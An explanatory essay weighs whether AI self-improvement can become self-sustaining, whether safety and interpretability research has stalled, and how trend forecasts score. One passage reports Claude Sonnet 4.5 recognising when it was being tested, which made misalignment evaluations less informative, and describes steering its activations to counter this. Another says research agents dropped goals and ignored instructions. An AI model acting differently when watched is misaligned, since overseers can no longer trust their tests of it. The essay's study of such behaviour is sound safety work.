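Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply an older growth model by Jones to AI. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to develop better AI, which then helps to develop the next version. The level in the model is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can get the same result with half the training compute:

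improvement per year = effort^λ × level^(1 − β)

Dividing both sides by the level gives the growth rate:

growth rate = effort^λ / level^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder each advance becomes as the level rises. If growth stays constant, λ/β equals the number of times the level has doubled divided by the number of times the effort has doubled.

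Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort came with about 5 doublings of density. Corn seed yields doubled roughly once while research effort doubled more than four times, or about 0.2 doublings of yield per doubling of effort.

Suppose AI does all the research and its effort is proportional to its own level. The growth rate is then proportional to level^(λ − β). If λ exceeds β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If β exceeds λ, the growing difficulty outweighs the extra effort and progress slows. If they are equal, growth continues at a constant rate.

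The table works through one case of each kind, starting from a level that takes 12 months to double.

| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 | 14.8 |
| Third | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Fourth | 6.4 | 22.4 |
| Fifth | 5.2 | 27.6 |
| Time for ten doublings | 4.7 years | 30 years |

Each doubling takes 19% less time than the last in the first case and 23% more in the second. The first case can't go on forever, since the equation gives an infinite level after about five years and four months. Long before that, the AI would run short of something the equation leaves out, such as chips.

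Returns to research are diminishing in both columns, because β is above zero. Research productivity in chip-making fell 18-fold, yet a ratio of 5 means that chip progress would have sped up if better chips had supplied proportionally more research effort. They didn't, because people designed the chips, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip did not make its designers twice as productive.

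### How strong the loop is in AI

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as has research effort, meaning staff and the computing power for experiments. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity in AI has therefore been falling by about two-thirds a year, compared with 7% for chips, even though AI's efficiency kept improving at the same pace. The ratio λ/β is about 1, which is the border between progress speeding up and slowing down.

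Whether the loop sustains itself then depends on how much extra research effort comes from better AI. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. For the next tripling to come just as fast, with no extra people or chips, those seven points must roughly triple the research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

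By one estimate, the actual gain is about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, nobody had clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, seven points raise the research effort 1.9-fold, and the rest has to come from people and chips.

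Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the loop further below the threshold. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average over 16 points may understate the latest value.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Their own survey lists estimates of yearly growth in efficiency from 1.5-fold, for pre-training small models, to tenfold, for all stages of development. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, as one estimate has it for pre-training the largest models, and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold rises to about 18%. With tenfold growth it drops to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. The figure for effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold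 in six months, and if effort is growing faster than they assumed, the threshold rises. The calculation can't support a confident forecast of either a runaway or a slowdown, because the choice of published estimate can determine whether the gain is above or below the threshold.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in researchers' productivity. A strong feedback loop with a long delay may look weak for some time, since each new model has to finish training and reach researchers before it can help them.

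### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam, who compared AI benchmarks with real work inside OpenAI and Google, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of other technologies, but doubts that its progress will become self-sustaining.

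Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI, where AI token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If we measure research effort by the number of experiments, a 1.6-fold rise over the 16 points in Cunningham and colleagues' example would be about 3% per point, a fifth of what the loop requires. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI's researchers also had more computing power over this period, so agents may account for only part of the 1.6-fold rise.

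A survey at OpenAI gives a similar number. The company asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of 60 with agents is worth a team of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

The number of experiments is a crude measure, however, because researchers can also make faster progress by choosing their experiments better or making fewer mistakes in the code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the fact that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the code was as good and as concise as before. If code has a weight of one-third among the things that research requires, for example, eight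 times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

| Evidence | Company | Implied gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments per researcher | OpenAI | 1.6 |
| Staff they would give up to keep agents | OpenAI | 1.7 |
| Merged code, as interpreted by Kwa | Anthropic | More than 2 |
| Engineers' own estimates for Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 4 |
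| Staff polls, October 2026 | Anthropic | 12 |

At 15% per point, the loop would need roughly a tenfold gain over 16 points. Only the poll results are that high, and they concern a newer model, which would need a larger gain. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Staff answered them with little thought, and a person who works 12 times faster on some tasks doesn't make the whole company 12 times faster.

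Controlled trials would be better than surveys, but they have become hard to run. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower. METR (2026) reported that when it began a larger trial that August, many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial probably understated how much AI helps, because the people most dependent on it were staying away.

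### What a thousand more agents add

Developers can also increase research effort by running more copies of an AI model. In a later essay, Naam argues that the gains from this fade quickly, which is a claim about λ. Some models of self-improvement assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, which means a λ of 1. Another, by Chan and colleagues, assumes that doubling the number makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which means a λ of about 1.4.

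Naam finds much smaller gains in experiments where many agents work on one hard problem. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.2, doubling output takes 32 times as many agents. At a power of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. The clearest results he found for large teams showed even weaker returns, with each tenfold increase in agents adding a fixed amount of output or less. With such returns, λ keeps shrinking as the team grows, so it eventually falls below β, however small β is.

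He accepts that many agents are useful for getting through many separate problems, and AI research has plenty of those, such as tuning data, finding bugs and speeding up code. His argument is therefore weaker for this work than for the conceptual breakthroughs that he thinks a self-sustaining loop may need. About 10,000 agents worked at the same time on OpenAI's proof about fluid flow, but that number doesn't show how much each agent contributed, which we could learn by running the same model with 100 agents.

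Naam also says the experiments are few and imperfect. They used the models that existed at the time, and a better model might divide a hard problem in ways earlier ones couldn't.

### How well agents do the research

Direct tests of whether AI can do AI research have had mixed results in 2026. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to work on the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious goals within a day, and they stopped with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. When their own automatic reviews found problems, they added caveats and continued. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, but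 the unspent money and ignored instructions don't depend on their judgment.

Agents do much better when they can measure success. Hugging Face gave an agent 11,000 hours on a high-end AI chip to find the best mixture of training data for a small model that reads images and text. The agent raised the average test score to 62.8%, from 58.8% with a mixture that Hugging Face's researchers had chosen after more than 200,000 chip-hours of work. But the agent started with the researchers' findings, and nobody asked it to decide whether data mixtures were the right thing to study.

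On another test, TasteVal, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts at designing experiments and interpreting the results, at about a thirtieth of their cost. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), this test helped persuade Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that fully autonomous AI self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. TasteVal has only eight tasks and doesn't test the choice of problem, which people still seem to do most of the time. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI researchers told the company that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came mainly from people, although one who worked on pre-training said an agent had suggested important ideas.

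### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that the loop is already speeding up progress comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own index has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

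METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with wide uncertainty. On those numbers, without AI's help, Anthropic would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before. People still directed the work, and the AI mostly assisted them.

This result depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz believes the speed-up is real, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) he concedes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate.

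Anthropic's own published figures were lower than METR's estimate, because METR counts the newest internal models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5 in September. A later document for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

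Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the problem in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a report of rapid progress could help the sale. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

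METR listed reasons why 1.9 could be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the speed-up could grow if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

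Some of these results surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts for 2025 had been too bold, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's report is evidence against Naam's September claim that there were no signs of acceleration, and weaker evidence against his claim that the loop can't sustain itself.

If a new tool doubles every researcher's output and then never improves again, progress speeds up at once. But the lab reaches harder problems sooner, and these gradually slow progress to its old pace. If λ equals β, the software ends up twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been, but improves no faster than before. A single year of doubled speed could be the start of a self-sustaining loop or part of a temporary rise like this one.

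Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary rise a growth spurt, and describe another way it could happen. If a training process has two parts that each use 50 units of compute, and AI makes one part ten times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if that part needed no compute, the total would only fall to 50, so progress would stall until AI could improve the other part too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be best at improving the parts whose results take few resources to check.

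### Observations that would settle the dispute

The easiest check is to see how the hidden models score once Anthropic releases them or their successors. Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year across the leading developers. If Anthropic's pace has almost doubled, and the same ratio applies to Epoch AI's index, its public models should gain about 27 points a year through 2027. A gain of about 14 points a year would suggest that METR measured a one-time jump or a quirk of Anthropic's own index. METR (2026) notes that capability trends are a lagging measure, because they reflect a speed-up in research only after it has produced a better model.

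A fast year on the index still wouldn't show that AI was sustaining the acceleration, since developers keep adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues' definition requires progress to speed up while those inputs stay constant. No company is likely to freeze hiring and purchases to test this, so researchers would have to work out each input's contribution from company records. They would need to know how much training compute each model used after 2024, and how research spending was split between staff, experiments and running agents. A slowdown in compute growth, which Whitfill and colleagues expect later this decade, would provide a natural test. If efficiency gains slowed too, the loop would be weaker than its supporters think.

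The two sides differ most directly on the gain in research effort per index point. A company could measure this gain by randomly giving teams either a new model or the previous one, then comparing how much they improved training after three months. This would also avoid METR's problem with programmers who refuse to work without AI, because every team would have an AI model. A gain of around 3% per point would support Naam's estimate. If the gain was consistently 15% or more for each new model, his estimate would be wrong, unless efficiency was also growing more slowly, relative to research effort, than Cunningham and colleagues assume.

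## Claims that AI safety techniques have stopped improving

Companies and universities also do research to make AI systems safer, for example by stopping them from helping with crimes or finding out why they gave a certain answer. Critics have claimed that some of this research has stopped producing better results. These claims are hard to score because few safety techniques have a long series of results on one fixed scale.

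Many existing safety tests mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, then measured how closely their results on safety benchmarks correlated with that score. A correlation of 100% means that a safety benchmark ranks the models in the same order as the capability score. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

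| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations in everyday situations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions about people | 33% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −67% |
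| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined tracked capability closely. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model, and they call presenting such a gain as safety progress "safetywashing." Benchmark scores can also mislead about whether safety techniques have stalled. If TruthfulQA scores stop rising, the test may be saturated. If sycophancy scores worsen, techniques for preventing sycophancy may still be improving, but too slowly to offset whatever makes bigger models more sycophantic.

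Even a sensible-looking measure of calibration can also reflect accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. Suppose one model is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ. On this common measure, where lower is better, the simplest form gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between language models' Brier scores and their accuracy, compared with 20% for a measure of calibration error alone.

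Researchers can avoid this by testing different techniques on the same model, though Ren and colleagues warn that people tend to drop such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. Their correlations also come from 2024 models, and some may have changed since. They left out research on what happens inside models, the field where claims of failure have been most prominent, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

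### What a sparse autoencoder does

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. Researchers want to interpret these numbers, but each one rarely has a single meaning. One artificial neuron may respond to legal language, Korean and lists of ingredients. A common explanation is that models store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

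A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long menu:

activations ≈ strength₁ × pattern₁ + strength₂ × pattern₂ + …

Researchers train it to make the following penalty as small as possible:

penalty = reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the patterns used

The first term keeps the sum close to the original activations. The second keeps most strengths at zero, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". For example, an autoencoder might have 100,000 patterns and use 50 of them for any one word. A researcher then collects the texts in which a pattern is strongest and tries to name the pattern. If it is strong whenever one person flatters another, the researcher might call it "flattery" and then watch for it or weaken it to see how the model's answers change.

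A larger λ gives fewer active patterns, which are easier to read, but a worse reconstruction. Researchers can measure both effects and spend years improving the balance without learning whether the patterns are useful.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks this happened to his own group. He writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve some mediocre metrics and didn't learn much. It then began testing its method, sparse autoencoders, on practical tasks. In March 2025 DeepMind's researchers announced that the results had been disappointing and that they were giving the method a lower priority. On one task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025).

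Nanda names two simpler methods that beat sparse autoencoders when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, with weights fitted to labelled examples, such as harmless and harmful messages. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. A probe can be expected to do well at detection because it can use all the information in the activations, including whatever an autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and because it is trained on labelled examples of the exact concept to be detected.

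Nanda said sparse autoencoders were "pretty great" when researchers didn't know what was going on and needed ideas. Researchers can't fit a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. So DeepMind's results were discouraging about using sparse autoencoders to detect known concepts, but fairly encouraging about using them to find new ones.

### The case that interpretability has returned almost nothing

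Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Safetywashing*, and Laura Hiscott wrote the essay in AI Frontiers. Their target is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its individual neurons and the circuits they form. They argue that companies and institutes have put talent and millions of dollars into it for over a decade and that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Their evidence is a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

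| Method | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Pictures of what excites a neuron (2015) | Neurons often respond to several unrelated things |
| Maps of which parts of an image matter to a model | A 2020 test set some of a model's layers to random values, and the maps barely changed |
| Naming a neuron in the language model BERT by its favourite sentences | In 2021 researchers tried other texts, and the pattern vanished |
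| Tracing a circuit in DeepMind's Chinchilla (2023) | It took months, and the circuit worked less well after a slight change in the task's format |
| Sparse autoencoders | They lost to a simple baseline in 2025 |

Hendrycks and Hiscott also give a reason to expect such failures. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a description that short captured what a model does, someone could presumably build a much smaller model that worked just as well. A short explanation therefore has to leave out unusual cases, where a model is most likely to do something dangerous.

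Hendrycks and Hiscott don't think the returns were ever large, so their claim isn't strictly one of diminishing returns.

The claim is that interpretability research as a whole is a dead end, which is hard to conclude from a string of failed methods because an unfinished search for the right method would look the same. The long record of effort does count in the claim's favour, as it did for naphthalene. But the naphthalene chemists worked on one process and could measure its performance, while interpretability researchers kept changing methods and had no agreed measure.

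The argument from size is strong against attempts to understand a whole model, but weaker when a researcher has a single question, such as whether the model is treating a conversation as a test. A doctor can likewise learn from a thermometer that a patient has a fever without understanding the rest of the body.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model. Hendrycks helped develop the technique, so he has an interest in its success, but DeepMind's results support him on this point because probes and steering vectors also use patterns across many neurons.

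### What supporters and a former pessimist reply

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University responds to the sceptics' claims one at a time. He points out that people designed neural networks and can inspect every part of them, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand. He also lists improvements to AI that came from looking inside models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of explaining an image classifier's decisions to find a better classifier. More recently, researchers studying how models keep track of word order found methods that helped models handle much longer texts.

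These examples contradict the claim that interpretability has produced nothing, but they are mostly gains in capability, and some count only because Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include any careful analysis of how networks behave. On safety he largely agrees with the critics, and wrote that he still had no success story to point to. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from its answers and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on testing its behaviour in the near term and invest in interpretability for later, when he expects such tests to start failing.

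Nanda describes a case in which a behavioural test did fail. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's evaluations, but it was also much better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts about being in a test with those on prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting the difference seemed to stop the model from treating the evaluation as a test, which made the evaluation informative again.

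This looks a lot like the success story that Potts was missing, though the method was very simple. Nanda says the field's more ambitious attempts at near-complete understanding were useless for this purpose. He also says researchers couldn't have done such work a year earlier, because models weren't yet good enough at recognizing when they were being tested. A simple technique had become more valuable because the models had changed, and a chart of the technique's own performance wouldn't show that.

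At least one early critic of interpretability has become less pessimistic. He had attacked nearly every argument that it would reduce the risks of AI, but sparse autoencoders worked better than he expected, and he later admitted he had been too confident. He also withdrew a warning that interpretability might do harm by making models more capable. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic method that beat ordinary ones on a realistic task. He also doubted that sparse autoencoders could prove a model safe, since one trained on a model's normal behaviour might contain no pattern for something the model does only in rare circumstances.

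### Was the method exhausted or replaced?

DeepMind's decision was mainly to move its researchers' effort to simpler tools that did some of the same jobs better, and to questions they could test on current models. Nanda now has his team follow its curiosity for about two weeks, then look for an objective task that shows whether it has found anything true and useful. Such tasks could eventually produce the kind of record the field lacks.

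DeepMind's decision doesn't show how much better sparse autoencoders could get, just as disk-drive makers who dropped a component didn't learn how far it could improve. Other companies kept working on interpretability as a whole. According to AI Frontiers, a month after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. That sets a date between 2030 and 2035, but people will need to agree on what would count as a scan. Hendrycks and Hiscott advise planning on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability will fail, but they give no date.

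### Image classifiers and the forecast of 90%

Researchers have measured one safety technique, adversarial training, on the same scale for many years. They have known since 2013 that changes people hardly notice in a picture can make an image classifier mistake a dog for a ship. Adversarial training is the main defence. Developers include these altered pictures in the training data with their correct labels.

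The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats, horses and trucks. The testing software may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier still gets right. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies the same standard test to every entry, and its copy of April 2026 gives this series:

| Year of publication | Best robust accuracy so far | Gain in points |
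|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 15.5 |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 6.3 |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 0.7 |
| 2022 | 66.6% | 0 |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 4.5 |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 2.6 |
| 2025 to April 2026 | 73.7% | 0 |

The common test matters because some defences do very badly on it. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 2%, hardly better than a classifier with no defence. A 2024 entry scored 75.3% on the standard test but only 73.1% under a stronger evaluation, so it ranks second.

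An S-curve fitted at the end of 2022 would have had a ceiling of about 67%. The next year, researchers used better image generators to make 50 million synthetic training pictures, and the record rose by more than four points. The plateau was temporary, as it had been in the lighting industry.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) made a more careful forecast in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained classifiers of many sizes on sets of synthetic pictures that varied in number and quality. They then fitted the same form of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for language models, with training pictures in place of text.

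In their version, the minimum loss and the benefit of adding data also depend on the quality of the pictures. The formula helped them divide compute better between model size and data, and they set a record of 73.71%, which still stands. It also implied that robust accuracy would rise slowly, then level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic pictures.

Getting close to that level would take an impractical amount of compute. The record model took more than 10²¹ operations to train, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. That is about 50,000 times the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that further progress needed better training methods and network designs.

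They then looked at why the curve should stop at 90%. Three team members tried to label the 2,629 altered pictures that their best classifier had got wrong. If people would get all the others right, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90.5%, almost the same as the predicted ceiling. Many of the pictures no longer fitted their labels, because the alteration had left no clear object or had made a horse, for example, look like something else. With help from GPT-4's answers, the team judged 727 of the pictures invalid. Excluding those raises the classifier's score to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

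The ceiling therefore seems to come largely from the test, as with the faulty questions in MMLU. The evidence is thin, since the three people were all authors or their colleagues, and the pictures had been altered to fool the classifier rather than people. The close match between the two 90% figures could also be partly luck.

The predicted plateau is untested because the record is still 16 points below it. The forecast of slow progress has held so far, but the leaderboard has no entries from after 2024 and doesn't show how many people were still trying to beat the record.

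### Why the gap to human vision remains

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli agree that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision after more than a decade of research. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes a geometric reason. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Roughly speaking, real photographs of cats vary in only about 20 dimensions, but the images that an ordinary classifier confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060. Most of those images look like noise to a person.

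A region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to almost every point. In a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues calculate that the average squared distance from a random image to such a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region goes from few dimensions to all of them. A picture of a dog would therefore always be close to an image that the network classifies as a cat. Among the 18 networks they checked, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, though even the best were far from the human figure.

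If they are right, the obstacle is how current networks represent a concept. It would be a limit of present designs, like the lenses in early chip-making, and a new kind of network might remove it. But the comparison of 18 networks can't prove that the number of dimensions causes the weakness, and nobody yet knows how to train a network with regions as narrow as a person's.

The series also leaves out progress on unaltered pictures, which adversarial training usually makes a classifier worse at recognizing. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with the best ordinary one, which gets 99.5% right, and found that they were 12 points worse on average. Bunzel argues that papers on robustness hide this gap by not reporting how accurate an undefended classifier can be. But the gap has narrowed. The leading robust classifier of 2018 got 87.1% of unaltered pictures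 right, and the record holder gets 93.7%, so its error rate is about half as high. The gap is still large on harder sets of pictures. The ten most robust classifiers are 13 points behind the best ordinary one on ImageNet and 21 points behind on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

### Whether safety has to keep pace

By the simplest standard, defences for image classifiers improved greatly between 2018 and 2024. The best classifiers withstood attacks much more often, while the limit on how much an attacker could change each picture stayed the same. Most safety techniques don't face such a fixed opponent, so they can improve and still become easier to defeat if their opponents improve faster.

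People who disagree about whether safety research is progressing may be answering different questions. One is whether a technique has improved, which researchers should test by comparing the old and new versions on the same model. Another is whether the danger has fallen, which requires testing the newest techniques on the newest models against attackers' current abilities. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models had more knowledge that could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and were somewhat easier to prompt into misbehaving. Safeguards for these models therefore have to improve just to keep the risk from rising.

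Safety techniques can also lose value without research slowing down. Anthropic's misalignment evaluations were no worse than before, but they revealed less about Sonnet 4.5 than about earlier models because Sonnet 4.5 was better at recognising them. A safety team may have to do a lot of work just to replace tests and safeguards that better models have made obsolete, so measures of overall safety could stay flat even if the team's research was as productive as ever.

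More capable models can also help safety research. Nanda thinks researchers can now study far more of the important safety problems directly, because current models show behaviour that earlier ones couldn't. AI agents may contribute to the research too. They have done best where they can measure success, so they are more likely to speed up work on problems with a clear score, such as robustness, than attempts to explain what a model is doing.

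## How forecasting methods have scored

Trend extrapolation assumes that a measure will keep changing at its past rate, with an error range taken from past deviations. People can apply it without knowing anything about the technology, so a claim of diminishing returns is useful as a forecast only if it is more accurate than extrapolation.

### Testing the rule on past technologies

Researchers can test a forecasting rule on past data, a method called hindcasting. For example, they use only a product's data up to 1985 to forecast its cost in 1995, then compare the forecast with the actual cost. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six previously proposed formulas this way on 62 products, from transistors to beer.

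A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year, did well. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft, did slightly better. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two came out close because production usually grew exponentially, so the doublings came at regular intervals. If cost falls as production to the power −w, and production grows at the rate g, then:

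yearly rate of fall in cost = w × g

The two laws disagree only when g, the growth rate of production, changes. Suppose that each doubling of production cuts cost by 20%. If production doubles every two years, cost falls by 10.6% a year. If doubling starts to take four years, Wright's law predicts a fall of 5.4% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10.6%. Wright's law can therefore be used to forecast a slowdown from slower growth in an input, as Whitfill and colleagues' model does for compute. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two laws' errors mostly have the same sign and a similar size, so past data can't settle which law to trust when growth changes.

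Nagy and colleagues dropped one formula, which combined the two laws. It fitted past costs well but made large, inconsistent errors in predicting later ones. The logistic curve for METR's time horizons also fitted the original data closely but not new data.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong an extrapolation is likely to be. They model cost as a random walk with drift:

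y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, and μ (mu) is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling. The last term, n(t), is a random shock. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ, then extends that rate τ (tau) years ahead. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is roughly:

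typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from the τ future shocks. The second comes from error in estimating the drift, and it grows with each year of the forecast and shrinks with more data.

Farmer and Lafond found K = 0.15 for solar panels. With m = 20 and τ = 10, τ²/m is 5, so the typical error is 0.15 × √(10 + 5), or about 0.58. Because y is a logarithm, this error corresponds to a factor of e^0.58, or about 1.8, in either direction. The actual cost should fall within that range about two times in three.

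In practice the errors were bigger, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond's formula matched their 6,391 hindcasts only after they added a carry-over of strength 0.63 from each year's shock to the next. The carry-over widens the range in the example to a factor of about 2.2.

| Years ahead | Simple formula, 5 years of data | Simple formula, 20 years of data | With carry-over, 20 years of data |
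|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

If a technology's cost has been falling by about 10% a year, the forecast for ten years ahead is 37% of today's cost. Based on the last column, a cost that had not fallen at all would be 1.3 typical errors above that forecast, and the chance of this is about 10%. Someone who says that such a technology has stopped improving therefore needs evidence strong enough to overcome odds of nine to one against the claim.

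The test makes extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and refined sugar. They used each product's whole record to decide, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done. Their error ranges therefore apply to technologies that did improve, and a new technology might, like nuclear power, show no clear improvement. They also found that progress was slightly slower than forecast when they looked more than about 11 years ahead, though few of their records were long enough to test this.

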